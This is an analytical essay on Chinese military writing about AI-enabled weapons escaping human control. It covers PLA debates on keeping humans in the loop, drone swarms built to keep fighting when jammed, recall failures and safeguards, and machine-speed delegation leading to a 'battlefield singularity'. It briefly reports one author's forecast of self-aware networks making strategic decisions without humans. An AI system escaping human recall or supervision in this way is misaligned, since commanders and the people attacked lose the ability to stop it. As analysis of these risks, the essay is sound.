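# Chinese military thinking on autonomous weapons that escape human control

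## How the Chinese military thinks about AI and who writes about its dangers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In October 2017 Xi told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", the Party's term for applying artificial intelligence to all military purposes. Officers, engineers and scholars have since written a great deal about how to do this. Some of them also warn that AI-enabled weapons could escape their commanders' control, and these warnings come from the same institutions that promote the weapons.

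The same writer sometimes both promotes military AI and draws attention to its dangers. In December 2017 Chen Dongheng published "Exert Great Effort to Promote Military Intelligentization" in *Study Times*, a Party newspaper. Less than three years later, he and Li Xinan told readers of *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, to pay attention to the security problems that intelligentization brings. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, draws on both articles. It also cites Li Xu, who accepted in 2019 that autonomous systems might one day need no human control but thought that granting them total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

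### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages according to the technology that decides it. In mechanized war, machines replaced human strength, and victory depended on having tanks, ships and aircraft with better mobility, range and firepower. From the 1990s, in "informatized" war, victory came to depend more on information technology and the networks that connect these platforms. The next stage is intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which AI takes over work that people used to do with computers, from interpreting sensor data to choosing targets.

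Chinese writers disagree about how sharp the break is. Iida sets out the main positions in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). Li Shijiang and his colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University expect a military revolution on the scale of gunpowder or the steam engine. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, sees AI as the successor to informatization, a strong technology that will change existing warfare gradually. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering argues that intelligentized war is a higher level of informatized war and may still be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops. Most of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read do not define the term. The two analysts conclude that the PLA will need some agreement on the basics before it can write a doctrine.

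Official language is more cautious than the theorists'. China's defence white paper of July 2019 said that war was still moving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized war was "on the horizon". In November 2020 the defence ministry said the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization. The PLA was therefore theorising about the third stage, intelligentization, before it had completed the second, informatization.

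The theorists have kept an idea from informatized war that matters a good deal for the question of control. They see the opponent as a whole network of sensors that find targets, links that carry the data, commanders who decide and weapons that strike. PLA authors call this network a "system of systems". Blinding the sensors or cutting the links can make a whole fleet useless, whereas sinking a ship removes only one platform. Michael Dahm, writing in the American journal War on the Rocks in 2020, described the PLA's aim as using AI to paralyse an adversary in this way while defending its own network. As he reads the Chinese texts, the ultimate goal is to adapt one's own system faster than the other side can adapt theirs.

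The PLA plans to attack enemy networks and has to expect attacks on its own. Luo Fengqi wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2020 that military AI depends on electricity, information networks and command centres, and that a strike on any of these degrades it. The PLA therefore has a reason to want weapons that keep working when they lose contact with headquarters. It also has a reason to let machines make decisions that people would make too late, and both steps reduce commanders' control.

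### Who writes, and for whom

Five kinds of institution produce most of the relevant texts.

- The National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upward and writes one of the PLA's core strategy textbooks.
- The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's engineering university; one of its laboratories works on precision guidance and automatic target recognition.
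- The Academy of Military Science (AMS) is the PLA's highest-level research institute for military science.
- The defence industry consists largely of state-owned groups such as the missile maker CASIC, one of whose senior designers has promised cruise missiles that commanders can either steer in real time or fire and forget.
- *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, prints many of the short articles through which outsiders follow the debate.

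NDU revised its textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, in August 2020 under the direction of its deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang. Joel Wuthnow compared the revision with the 2017 text in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. The editors explain in their postscript that they had to catch up with the shift from informatized to intelligentized war. A new passage describes the "rapid development of military intelligentization", and most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to build. The navy chapter, for instance, calls for "intelligentized equipment" where the 2017 text dealt with mechanized and informatized systems. The book also has chapters on preventing and managing military crises and on controlling the course of a war, so it teaches officers both to want AI and to fear uncontrolled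 escalation. It is teaching material, not doctrine in itself, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* describes it as "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

Pollpeter and Kerrigan used a broader sample. They searched Chinese media for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" from the day of Xi's speech in October 2017 to the beginning of December 2020, and found 52 articles from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. *PLA Daily* published 69 percent of the articles, and AMS researchers wrote more than a quarter. When Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted the articles by theme, they found that cooperation between humans and machines came up in 34 and ethical problems in 11.

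The search terms had nothing to do with danger, so the sample gives some idea of how often worries appear in writing meant mainly to promote military AI. But newspaper articles tend to skip technical questions, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out, and the sample ends in 2020, so it does not show what PLA authors think of the far more capable AI systems built since.

### Where the human stands

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is essentially the definition in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, though China's diplomats use a much narrower one at the United Nations. Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop can only watch and intervene. A person *out of* the loop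 has no role once the weapon is active.

In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Kania (2020) writes that the PLA has no known counterpart to the American directive. She also found "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners want for any use of force, less established in Chinese writing than in the American debate. Chinese authors still debate how much control people should keep, and most of those in the CNA survey want people to stay in charge. Several base this on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, not weapons, decide wars. Others doubt that a machine can imitate the cunning and flexibility with which the PLA won its early campaigns against stronger enemies.

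Keeping humans in charge can still leave them little control over tactical decisions. In a *PLA Daily* article of April 2019, which Iida summarises, Yuan Yun and two colleagues at AMS divided military decisions into three levels. People make the strategic decisions, such as when to start and end fighting or how to control weapons that can cause mass casualties, and AI may only assist. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate resources, commanders may transfer part of their authority to AI. At the tactical level, Yuan and his colleagues expect AI to play the central part because it reacts much faster, and they would give it command in air defence, missile defence and network defence. They count selecting targets and permitting attacks as part of tactical authority. For politically sensitive operations, special objectives and complex environments, they say a human should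 command directly even at this level.

A minority goes further. Li Minghai of NDU took AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as a sign that deep neural networks will eventually put people "out of the loop". Iida reports that Li also foresees networks with a deepening self-awareness that make strategic decisions without human involvement. Li describes this as a gain in military effectiveness, but his forecast closely resembles what other Chinese authors describe as a catastrophe.

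Kania saw no clear evidence in 2020 that the PLA was more inclined than other armed forces to remove people from decisions. It may be less inclined, because Chinese leaders prize centralised control of the army. She points out that they may hesitate to hand that control to individual officers, let alone machines, for fear of losing what they call the Party's "absolute command". She thought it almost certain that at least one person, Xi himself, would stay in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons. It is harder to predict what Chinese leaders would do if requiring human approval became a liability in combat, and Kania did not claim to know.

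### "AI weapons" and "intelligentized weapons"

In academic and technical texts, Chinese strategists and scientists use the terms "AI weapons" (人工智能武器) and "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). The PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapons" as early as 2011. Kania translates the core of the entry as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The entry also lists typical components, including knowledge bases and decision aids, which suggests that its compilers had earlier, rule-based expert systems in mind.

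She reads the preference for "intelligentized" over "autonomous" as a sign that the interest lies more in a weapon's intelligence than in its independence. "Autonomous" describes how independent a weapon is from its operator, while "intelligentized" describes how cleverly it finds and engages a target, so some Chinese engineers grade systems by "levels of intelligence". An unmanned, partly automatic weapon can have little of either quality. Political habit probably also plays a part, since Xi's instructions use the word "intelligentization" and authors who want to be in line with them have good reason to use it too.

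A weapon can be intelligentized without being autonomous, or the reverse. A drone with excellent image recognition whose operator approves every shot is intelligentized but not autonomous. A crude gun turret that fires at anything warm is autonomous but not very intelligent. The dictionary definition does not separate the two properties either, because a weapon can destroy targets "automatically" with or without a person's prior approval. So a Chinese warning about intelligentized weapons is a warning about autonomy only if its author also describes what the human operator can still do.

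It is also hard for outsiders to tell which weapons fit either label, because a drone looks the same whether an operator or a computer is flying it. In April 2020, Kania knew of no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA's own definition, although several came close in function.

### Four meanings of "out of control"

Chinese authors who fear a loss of control do not all fear the same event, and four possibilities need to stay apart.

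One way a weapon can escape human control is that nobody can recall it. If a drone loses its radio link and is programmed to carry on, it may do exactly what its programmers intended, but a commander who changes his mind or learns of a ceasefire can no longer stop it.

A weapon may also do something nobody expected, even when its radio link works. For example, the software might mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, and the operator might notice too late. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found much concern about such failures among the Chinese writers they studied, who worry that AI cannot cope with corrupted data, fails when the enemy tries a new tactic, and may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers.

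A crisis can escalate beyond human control even when every weapon works as designed. One side's system reacts to a movement, the other side's system reacts to that reaction, and the exchange goes further than either government wanted before officials have had time to confer. The CNA survey contains almost nothing on this risk. Some of the writers it covers welcome AI because it makes a first strike easier, and one calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of the escalation that such a strike might cause.

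Finally, an AI may become too advanced for its superiors to supervise. They still receive and sign its plans, but they can no longer judge whether the plans are good or whether the system is pursuing the purpose they gave it. Li Minghai's self-aware networks would fall into this category, whether or not he sees them that way.

These dangers call for different remedies. A more robust radio link helps with the drone that nobody can recall, but not with the case of the bus, which calls for testing and for limits on where a weapon may operate. These measures don't prevent two reliable systems from driving each other into a war. That requires slower procedures and some understanding between the governments. Giving a person the authority to stop an AI helps little if that person cannot tell when to use it.

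The following sections discuss the causes of losing human control in turn: networks that keep fighting when cut off, decisions made too fast for people to follow, unreliable models, automated reactions between rival forces, and AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

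## Weapon networks built to keep fighting without contact with commanders

A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link, so an enemy can cut off its instructions by filling the control frequency with noise. This jamming has become a standard defence in Ukraine. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone trade publication, Russian electronic warfare at first neutralised 90 percent of Ukraine's drones. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would also have to expect jamming, along with heavy losses to missiles, guns and lasers.

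Chinese military authors know well that losing communications can disable a weapon network, because they plan to exploit this weakness in others' networks. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), written for CNA, surveys Chinese military and technical writing on drones, most of it from 2020 to 2024. Much of that writing concerns swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with each other and do not each need a pilot. One Chinese team working on countermeasures wrote in 2023 that blocked communications leave a swarm's function "limited or even useless".

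Xie Weipeng and two colleagues published a plan for defending against a drone swarm in May 2024. While the swarm is more than 200 kilometres from its target, artillery fires at the launch platforms. Between 200 and 50 kilometres, the defenders use air-defence missiles, and electronic warfare units disrupt the drones' links to their ground stations and to each other. Lasers, microwave weapons and anti-aircraft guns target any drones that come closer. An attacker facing this defence would want a swarm that can operate without either kind of link.

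The PLA is also trying to make the communications link harder to break. In December 2024, Hou Jie, a senior engineer with the PLA's Unit 31567, and his team described a mobile battlefield 5G base station in the Chinese journal *Telecommunications Science*. The PLA developed it with the state-owned operator China Mobile, partly to connect large numbers of drones and ground robots. According to Report.az's *China rolls out world's first military-proof 5G* (2024), which relays a South China Morning Post report, the station serves at least 10,000 users within 3 kilometres. It carries 10 gigabits per second in total with a delay under 15 milliseconds, even under interference and while troops advance at 80 kilometres an hour.

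These figures come from the developers, and Tomás, in *China claims first 5G base stations for military use*, presents "world's first" as a Chinese claim. If 10,000 users share 10 gigabits per second equally, each gets 1 megabit per second, which is enough for orders and position reports but hardly for good video from every robot. The antenna must rise no more than 3 metres so that the vehicle can pass under trees and between buildings, and this low height limits the range.

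A better link of this kind strengthens the commander's control because it can carry orders to stop as well as orders to attack. But a fixed-wing drone soon flies beyond a 3-kilometre radius, and a vehicle that connects thousands of machines is an attractive target. There is therefore still a reason to build drones that can operate without the station.

### How a swarm works without a central controller

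In the simplest kind of swarm, every drone reports to and takes instructions from one controller. This makes the swarm easy to supervise, but also easy to defeat, since losing the controller stops every drone. With peer-to-peer coordination, each drone shares its position, sightings and current task with the drones within communication range. If a drone on its way to a radar station crashes, another takes over its task, so an enemy cannot stop the swarm by destroying any single drone.

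PLA writers value this tolerance of losses. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at NUDT, the PLA's engineering university, imagines swarms of thousands or even tens of thousands of drones. He writes that losing hundreds of them will "not affect combat ability" (Ditter's translation).

A standard result from the mathematics of random networks illustrates how many members a network can lose and still stay largely connected, though it does not describe any Chinese system. Suppose that each member has on average *k* links to other members, chosen at random, and that the enemy destroys a random share *f* of the members. Each survivor then has on average *k*(1 − *f*) working links, so a message that starts with one survivor reaches about that many others, each of which passes it on. The message can spread through a large part of the network if this number is greater than 1, but below 1 it soon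 dies out because the network has broken into small pieces. With *k* = 10, the limit is *f* = 0.9, so one large connected part survives losses of up to about 90 percent.

If a swarm of 200 drones with ten links each lost half its drones, about 99 of the remaining 100 would stay connected. If it lost 160, about 32 of the last 40 would still form one group. As losses approach the limit of 90 percent, the connected group shrinks quickly. A swarm with one central controller could fail after losing a single member.

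Real swarms would break up sooner than this because drones link to their neighbours rather than to random members, hills block radio waves, and a jammer affects a whole area at once. An enemy may also be able to pick out the drones with the most connections. The calculation explains why engineers want to remove the centre, but the 90 percent figure is not a forecast for a battle.

A commander can still halt a swarm that coordinates peer to peer if he can contact one drone and that drone can relay his order to the rest. He loses control when the drones also have permission to search and attack without hearing from anyone. Chinese engineers now claim to have built swarms that can do at least part of this.

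### What Chinese engineers have shown and claimed

Chinese drone swarm tests have grown larger. In 2020 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) tested a ground vehicle that launched 48 fixed-wing drones. In May 2021 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a CETC launcher for up to 200 drones. Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, called that test an important step towards a "true swarm", which suggests he did not think the PLA had one yet.

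In January 2026 CCTV showed a test by NUDT and reported that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. The drones can switch between scouting, acting as decoys and attacking, and they divide these tasks among themselves. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, quotes the NUDT researcher Xiang Xiaojia, who says they do this through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". He also says his colleagues tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that drones with this algorithm could plan their own flight paths and continue to search an area. He does not say whether a jammed drone would also attack what it finds.

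An operator who "controls" 200 drones sets objectives and watches a screen while software handles the flight paths, spacing and division of tasks. DroneXL points out that nobody can steer 200 aircraft by hand if the software fails in mid-flight. It also assumes that the test took place under clear skies, over terrain that the team had mapped beforehand, and without enemy fire. CCTV makes such programmes to impress, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it could do in combat.

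CETC presented its Atlas system in March 2026. According to the script of CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), one launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in under two and a half minutes. One operator can control up to 96 drones. For the demonstration, CETC's engineers set up three similar-looking targets on a test range. The system identified the command vehicle among them, and a drone struck it. Before the strike, an engineer, Zhang Wei, announced, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." Somebody was evidently watching the attack, but the script does not mention any jamming of the swarm or whether the observer could have called off the strike.

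State television described Atlas as "one person flying nearly 100 kites with a single line" (quoted in Vozpópuli), which implies a firm connection between the operator and every drone. But in another state television passage, quoted in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford 2026), CETC's own engineers say that the drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

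If the claim is true, cutting the signal does not affect the mission. But it is unclear which signal the engineers mean. Drones that finish a mission "together" may have lost contact only with the operator and still be linked to each other, or they may have lost all links and each be following a plan stored on board. Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese companies say similar things about their own products. This is weak support, since those companies also have products to sell.

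### A "100 percent kill rate" in simulation

The most widely quoted claim of 2026 concerns an algorithm called Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR). Its developers work at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, which are not part of the PLA. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presented the method in China's main aeronautics journal in May. It addresses the problem of jamming that keeps splitting a swarm's network into fragments while targets appear, move and disappear.

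In this method, each drone keeps its own map of the battle, a diagram that represents other drones, targets and unsearched areas as different kinds of object. When a sensor or link fails, the drone uses stored observations instead. When a link works, it selects the information that matters most for coordination and gives it more weight. The software then assigns targets to drones and sets how much each drone should commit to a target, and a lower level turns these decisions into flight commands. Each drone can therefore keep making reasonable choices with incomplete information.

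Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated mission in which drones search several areas and attack what they find. The swarm completed 37.14 percent more of its tasks than swarms under conventional rule-based software. Each decision took milliseconds, compared with seconds for a program that works out the best plan for the whole swarm. Even with a very short communication range, the success rate was still 94 percent. This result doesn't show how the swarm would perform with no links at all, and it depends on a scenario the researchers wrote themselves.

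SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) reports a higher figure, attributing to the researchers a "100 percent kill rate" in simulations. DroneXL gives good reason to ignore it. A perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software, because weather, deception, damaged sensors and civilians all make real combat harder. HG-STR is a published algorithm, not a weapon in service, and its developers list test flights using small onboard computers as future work.

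The phrase that made HG-STR famous, "find and kill them all", also came from someone other than its developers, a "Beijing-based defense expert" whom the South China Morning Post did not name. The expert was imagining a possible future use in which drones cut off from human command would have that phrase as their final order. The developers' abstract is about completing missions despite bad communications, and it does not mention recall or human supervision. The further improvements that SOFX attributes to the developers deal with delayed signals and corrupted data, so they are also meant to make the swarm harder to stop.

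Even if one discounts every number, NUDT, CETC and the universities are clearly all working to make jamming, the cheapest way to stop a drone, less effective. But the technology that lets a drone keep operating despite enemy jamming may also let it continue when its own commander wants to recall it but cannot reach it.

### When a recall order does not arrive

Suppose, again as an illustration, that two governments agree on a ceasefire while 200 drones are in the air. The commander sends a recall order, and each drone has a 95 percent chance of receiving it, independently of the others. On average, 10 drones miss the order and keep fighting. The probability that all 200 stop is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. For a 99 percent chance of stopping every drone, the probability that any one drone misses the order would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 20,000.

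Ten armed drones that miss a recall order may be enough to wreck a ceasefire, because the other side cannot know that they missed it. A communications link that is excellent for most purposes is therefore not reliable enough for a recall, and larger swarms make the problem worse.

Sending the order three times helps less if the attempts fail for the same reason, as they often will. A drone behind a mountain or inside a jammed area that misses the first order will probably miss the next two as well. If the attempts were independent, a drone would miss all three with a probability of only 0.000125, and the chance that the whole swarm stops would rise to 97.5 percent.

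In a well-connected swarm whose drones relay orders, one drone that hears the recall can pass it to all the others, so there need not be any single stragglers. If jamming has split the swarm, however, a whole group can miss the order together. The average number of drones that fight on may then be no higher, but a failure involves forty drones still coordinating their attacks rather than ten scattered ones.

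Designers must decide what a drone does when it stops receiving orders. The drone cannot tell whether nothing has changed, the enemy is jamming its communications, headquarters has been destroyed or a recall order was lost. A swarm programmed to keep fighting is more resilient but harder to control than one programmed to stop. The choice also matters diplomatically, because China's diplomats list the impossibility of termination among the characteristics of the weapons they would ban.

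### What safeguards cost

The strictest safeguard is for a drone to fly home or disable itself as soon as it loses contact. Many civilian drones fly home automatically when this happens. In war, an enemy could defeat drones that follow this rule by jamming their communications. The jamming that Xie and his colleagues plan for the zone between 200 and 50 kilometres would send the whole swarm home without a shot. A drone also needs to know where it is to fly home, and a Chinese article in Ditter's survey describes a Russian anti-drone gun that jams all four global satellite navigation systems, including China's BeiDou. If a drone comes down and disables itself instead, the enemy may capture its software.

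A grace period softens the rule. For example, a drone could continue for ten minutes after its last contact and then turn back. At 100 kilometres an hour it would cover about 17 kilometres in that time, so it could cross a narrow belt of jamming but not fight inside one for an hour. The designers would also have to decide what counts as contact. If a message from another drone is enough, drones that have lost contact with their commander can keep restarting each other's ten minutes indefinitely.

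Limits on time and area work without a radio link because they are stored on board the drone, which stops when its time runs out or it reaches the edge of its zone. The Hague Convention of 1907 set a similar time limit for drifting contact mines, which must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. In the ceasefire example, a 30-minute limit would not save people attacked by the ten stragglers in the first half hour, but it would end the danger after that. An area limit would keep the danger inside the zone, provided that the drone's navigation still works.

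Short time limits suit a single strike on a known target much better than a long operation, and the PLA is considering long operations. In 2020, NUDT researchers proposed using swarms to watch enemy positions for long periods during an island landing. In 2024, the PLA engineer Chen Huijie and his colleagues simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only unmanned systems. If the drones in a blockade stop every half hour, it needs either a constant supply of replacements or a reliable link to renew their permission, and the enemy will be jamming that link.

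Commanders can also restrict a drone to certain classes of target before launch, such as radar stations or warships. This reduces the harm that a lost drone can do, particularly to civilians, if the software recognises its targets correctly. But it does not stop the drone from attacking after a ceasefire, because a warship still looks the same as it did before. An enemy can get around a narrow list by using equipment that is not on it, and broadening the list makes dummies more useful to the enemy. Xie and his colleagues recommend using false targets with the right infrared and radar signature.

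A stop order that drones pass to each other reduces a swarm's resilience the least, since it uses connections the swarm needs anyway. But the enemy will try to forge any message that can halt the swarm, so the order needs strong encryption and some proof of who sent it. To keep the enemy out, Wu Minwen recommends giving each part of a large swarm its own encryption and changing it constantly. These measures could also shut out a drone's own commander, because a drone that missed the last change of code might reject a genuine recall as a fake.

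No combination of these measures gives a commander both a swarm that jamming cannot stop and a recall that always works. He can get much of both by limiting how long, where and against what targets the drones may fight without contact, but he must set those limits before launch, when he knows least about how the battle will go.

### What PLA authors write about losing a swarm

Among the Chinese authors in Ditter's survey, Wu Minwen fears that the algorithms in charge of a swarm carry the "danger of being deciphered by our opponents". Wang Yingxun of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics explains that controlling a swarm is much harder than flying single drones on a fixed script. Specialists at the Academy of Military Science warned in 2024 that unmanned equipment could not yet replace most soldiers. These concerns are about enemy interference or poor performance. None of the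 authors in the survey warns that a swarm could work perfectly and still be impossible for its own side to call back.

The silence is limited evidence. Ditter was looking for operational concepts, especially for Taiwan, and most of his sources are articles about how useful swarms are. Requirements for a recall function would more likely appear in classified specifications than in a magazine. Chinese authors do write about losing control of AI weapons, as the CNA study of intelligentized warfare found, but they tend to do so in essays on ethics or on war in general. The engineers who write about swarm communications treat a lost link as a fault to overcome.

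Chinese writers also cite American programmes to justify their own. In 2021 NUDT's journal *National Defense Technology* called for faster work on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from US advances. By 2023, however, the magazine *Weapon* called China's progress "quite encouraging" compared with a US Navy project for a drone mothership, which it said had failed because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of commanding the drones from a ship.

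The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which is meant to field AI-enabled swarms by 2027, has had trouble. DroneXL lists an unmanned boat that drifted off after its steering failed, a delayed drone launch, and target-recognition software that did not work in exercises. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had moved the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The hardest problem so far has been connecting drones from different manufacturers. NUDT avoids this problem by developing the whole system itself, but a serious flaw in its software would affect every drone at once.

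Like the PLA, the American armed forces want swarms that survive jamming, but they have a published rule for lost contact. Under the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its communications may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already chosen. If a fully autonomous weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for further instructions.

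## Machine speed and the shrinking role of the commander

A commander can lose control of a swarm even when his radio link works, because the drones may require more decisions than he can make in time. Speed is therefore a reason to let the drones act alone all the time, not only when jamming cuts the link.

The argument begins with AI shortening the time between finding a target and attacking it. If officers must approve each attack, their army loses targets while it waits, or the enemy fires first. So the army hands some of these decisions to software. Its rival does the same, and each then has a reason to hand over a little more. Officers may keep the right to approve attacks, but they have so many to approve that they stop examining them. Eventually the army removes the approval step because it only causes delay.

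### Why each side delegates

PLA authors usually make this argument with the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American colonel John Boyd's version of the decision cycle. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that the loop took about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The contributor concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look "dull and sluggish".

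By these figures, the loop became 432 times faster between 1991 and 2003, before modern AI existed. Most of the speedup came from better sensors and data links. The best-known armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh had pilots on the ground and were fast because they carried both the camera and the missile. So a much faster loop does not by itself require removing the person.

As the other steps speed up, the human decision accounts for more of the total delay. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020) documents Chinese authors describing the decision as the bottleneck of the loop. Suppose that finding and identifying a target takes nine minutes and an officer's decision takes one. The decision is a tenth of the total time, so speeding it up would save little. If AI cuts finding and identifying the target to nine seconds, the whole process takes 69 seconds,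 and the same one-minute decision accounts for 87 percent of it.

Another contributor, writing in PLA Daily (2020), called the resulting competition a "prisoner's dilemma". The author argued that the technology is not yet robust or predictable, but that armies will take steps that look very risky because no great power dares to fall behind. The author expected human supervision to weaken greatly or even disappear, first in tactical decisions and eventually in strategic ones.

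An example with invented numbers illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an army gains 3 points for being faster than its enemy, loses 3 for being slower, and loses 1 through accidents if it delegates decisions to machines. If neither army delegates, both score 0. If only one does, it scores 2 and the other scores −3. If both do, neither is faster and each scores −1. An army scores higher by delegating whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept their officers in charge.

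The result depends on how much harm accidents do. If delegation subtracts 4 points instead of 1, an army does better to keep its officers in control even when its rival has handed control to machines. Armies therefore race to delegate only if they believe speed is worth more than the accidents it causes. The PLA has no recent combat experience, so it has to guess the benefit of speed, the harm from accidents, and what the other side believes about both.

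Advice to Taiwan's navy shows how one side's use of AI pushes the other to automate. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, 張's article on PLA wargaming in the Taiwanese navy's journal, warns that the Chinese AI systems "War Skull" and "Prophet" shorten the decision cycle so much that Taiwan's commanders would fall behind. It recommends feeding these systems false data, but also building autonomous platforms and giving Taiwan's commanders AI decision aids. The systems' actual speed hardly affects the race to automate, because Taiwan has to prepare for the possibility that they are as fast as 張 fears.

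Speed matters more in some operations than in others. A ship may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, while a blockade lasts for weeks and leaves officers time to consult others by telephone. Faster decisions also gain little if forces must wait until the next day for more missiles. Tang Xueqin and two colleagues at the PLA's logistics engineering university argue that the speed of supply is a critical bottleneck for rapid strikes, as Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) report in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.

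### The battlefield singularity and hyperwar

Some PLA writers expect the race to end in a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a point after which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. The word comes from futurists, who use it for the moment when technology advances beyond human understanding. The military version is usually credited to the PLA writer Chen Hanghui. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made the idea known abroad and attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers".

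In Kania's account, commanders past this point are *on* the loop and no longer *in* it, meaning that they keep ultimate authority but take no part in individual combat decisions. Intelligent machines do most of the fighting, and people work as planners, administrators and commanders. NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, likewise found that Chinese writers expect people to withdraw from the front to the rear, where they will decide strategy and command campaigns.

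A person in the rear still has the right to stop the machines, so this is not yet a machine takeover, but it is less certain that he would notice in time that he should. Some PLA thinkers expect the development to go further. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, Kania cites authors who want to adapt training as people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and finally "outside the loop".

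The American counterpart is "hyperwar", a term promoted by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur. In *改變戰局的人工智慧*, an article published in Chinese by Taiwan's defence ministry, Allen and Husain (2019) use the term for a new type of war that AI, combined with other technologies, will bring about at a speed nobody can fully foresee. They focus particularly on how this changes the balance of power. The side that could field more soldiers for longer has usually had the advantage, but a country's supply of fit young people matters less if autonomous systems can analyse intelligence, support decisions and kill.

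In both ideas, combat becomes too fast for people, but Allen and Husain ask which countries will gain power, while the Chinese writers ask what is left for the commander to do. The two ideas have since merged. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's study, uses "singularity" in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, for the point at which AI changes tactics so much that people cannot keep up. In CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), he uses "battlefield singularity" for his own warning to Western listeners.

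Nobody has defined a threshold for the singularity, such as a number of decisions per minute, so it is hard to say whether an army has reached it. Armies probably reach it one task at a time. Kania points out that air defence and missile defence on ships already involve a high degree of automation, in the American forces as well as others. People accepted long ago that a crew might be too slow for those tasks. It is unclear how many other tasks will follow, but attacks by large swarms are an obvious candidate.

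### What one supervisor can approve

This example uses assumed figures and does not describe NUDT's system, but its swarm of 200 drones is about as large as the one NUDT says a single person can control. If each drone proposes one target a minute, the supervisor receives 12,000 proposals an hour. If he needs 20 seconds to examine each one and decide, he can review 180 an hour, or 1.5 percent of them. To review them all, he would have to spend only 0.3 seconds on each. Giving each proposal 20 seconds would require 67 supervisors working without a break.

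Software can reduce the number of proposals by recognising when several drones have seen the same object. If ten drones report every target and the software merges their reports, 1,200 proposals an hour remain, still almost seven times too many.

Even a workload that the supervisor can handle causes delays. Suppose only 162 proposals an hour reach him, 90 percent of what he can clear. If they arrive at random, some come in bunches, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 90 seconds before he looks at one. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. An army that wants quick approval therefore has to keep its supervisors idle for much of the day, and few armies will want to pay for that.

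The commander can avoid the queue by making decisions in advance. He can set the same limits on targets and areas that restrain a drone out of contact, and he can add rules, for example that no drone may attack within 500 metres of a hospital or that every attack on a command post needs his personal approval.

This way of commanding suits the PLA better than one might expect from its reputation for rigid central control. Dahm writes that the PLA believes it can build command into the design of its systems and its plans before a war, so that forces still act as intended when they are cut off. This belief rests on a view of war as a scientific process whose outcomes planners can calculate.

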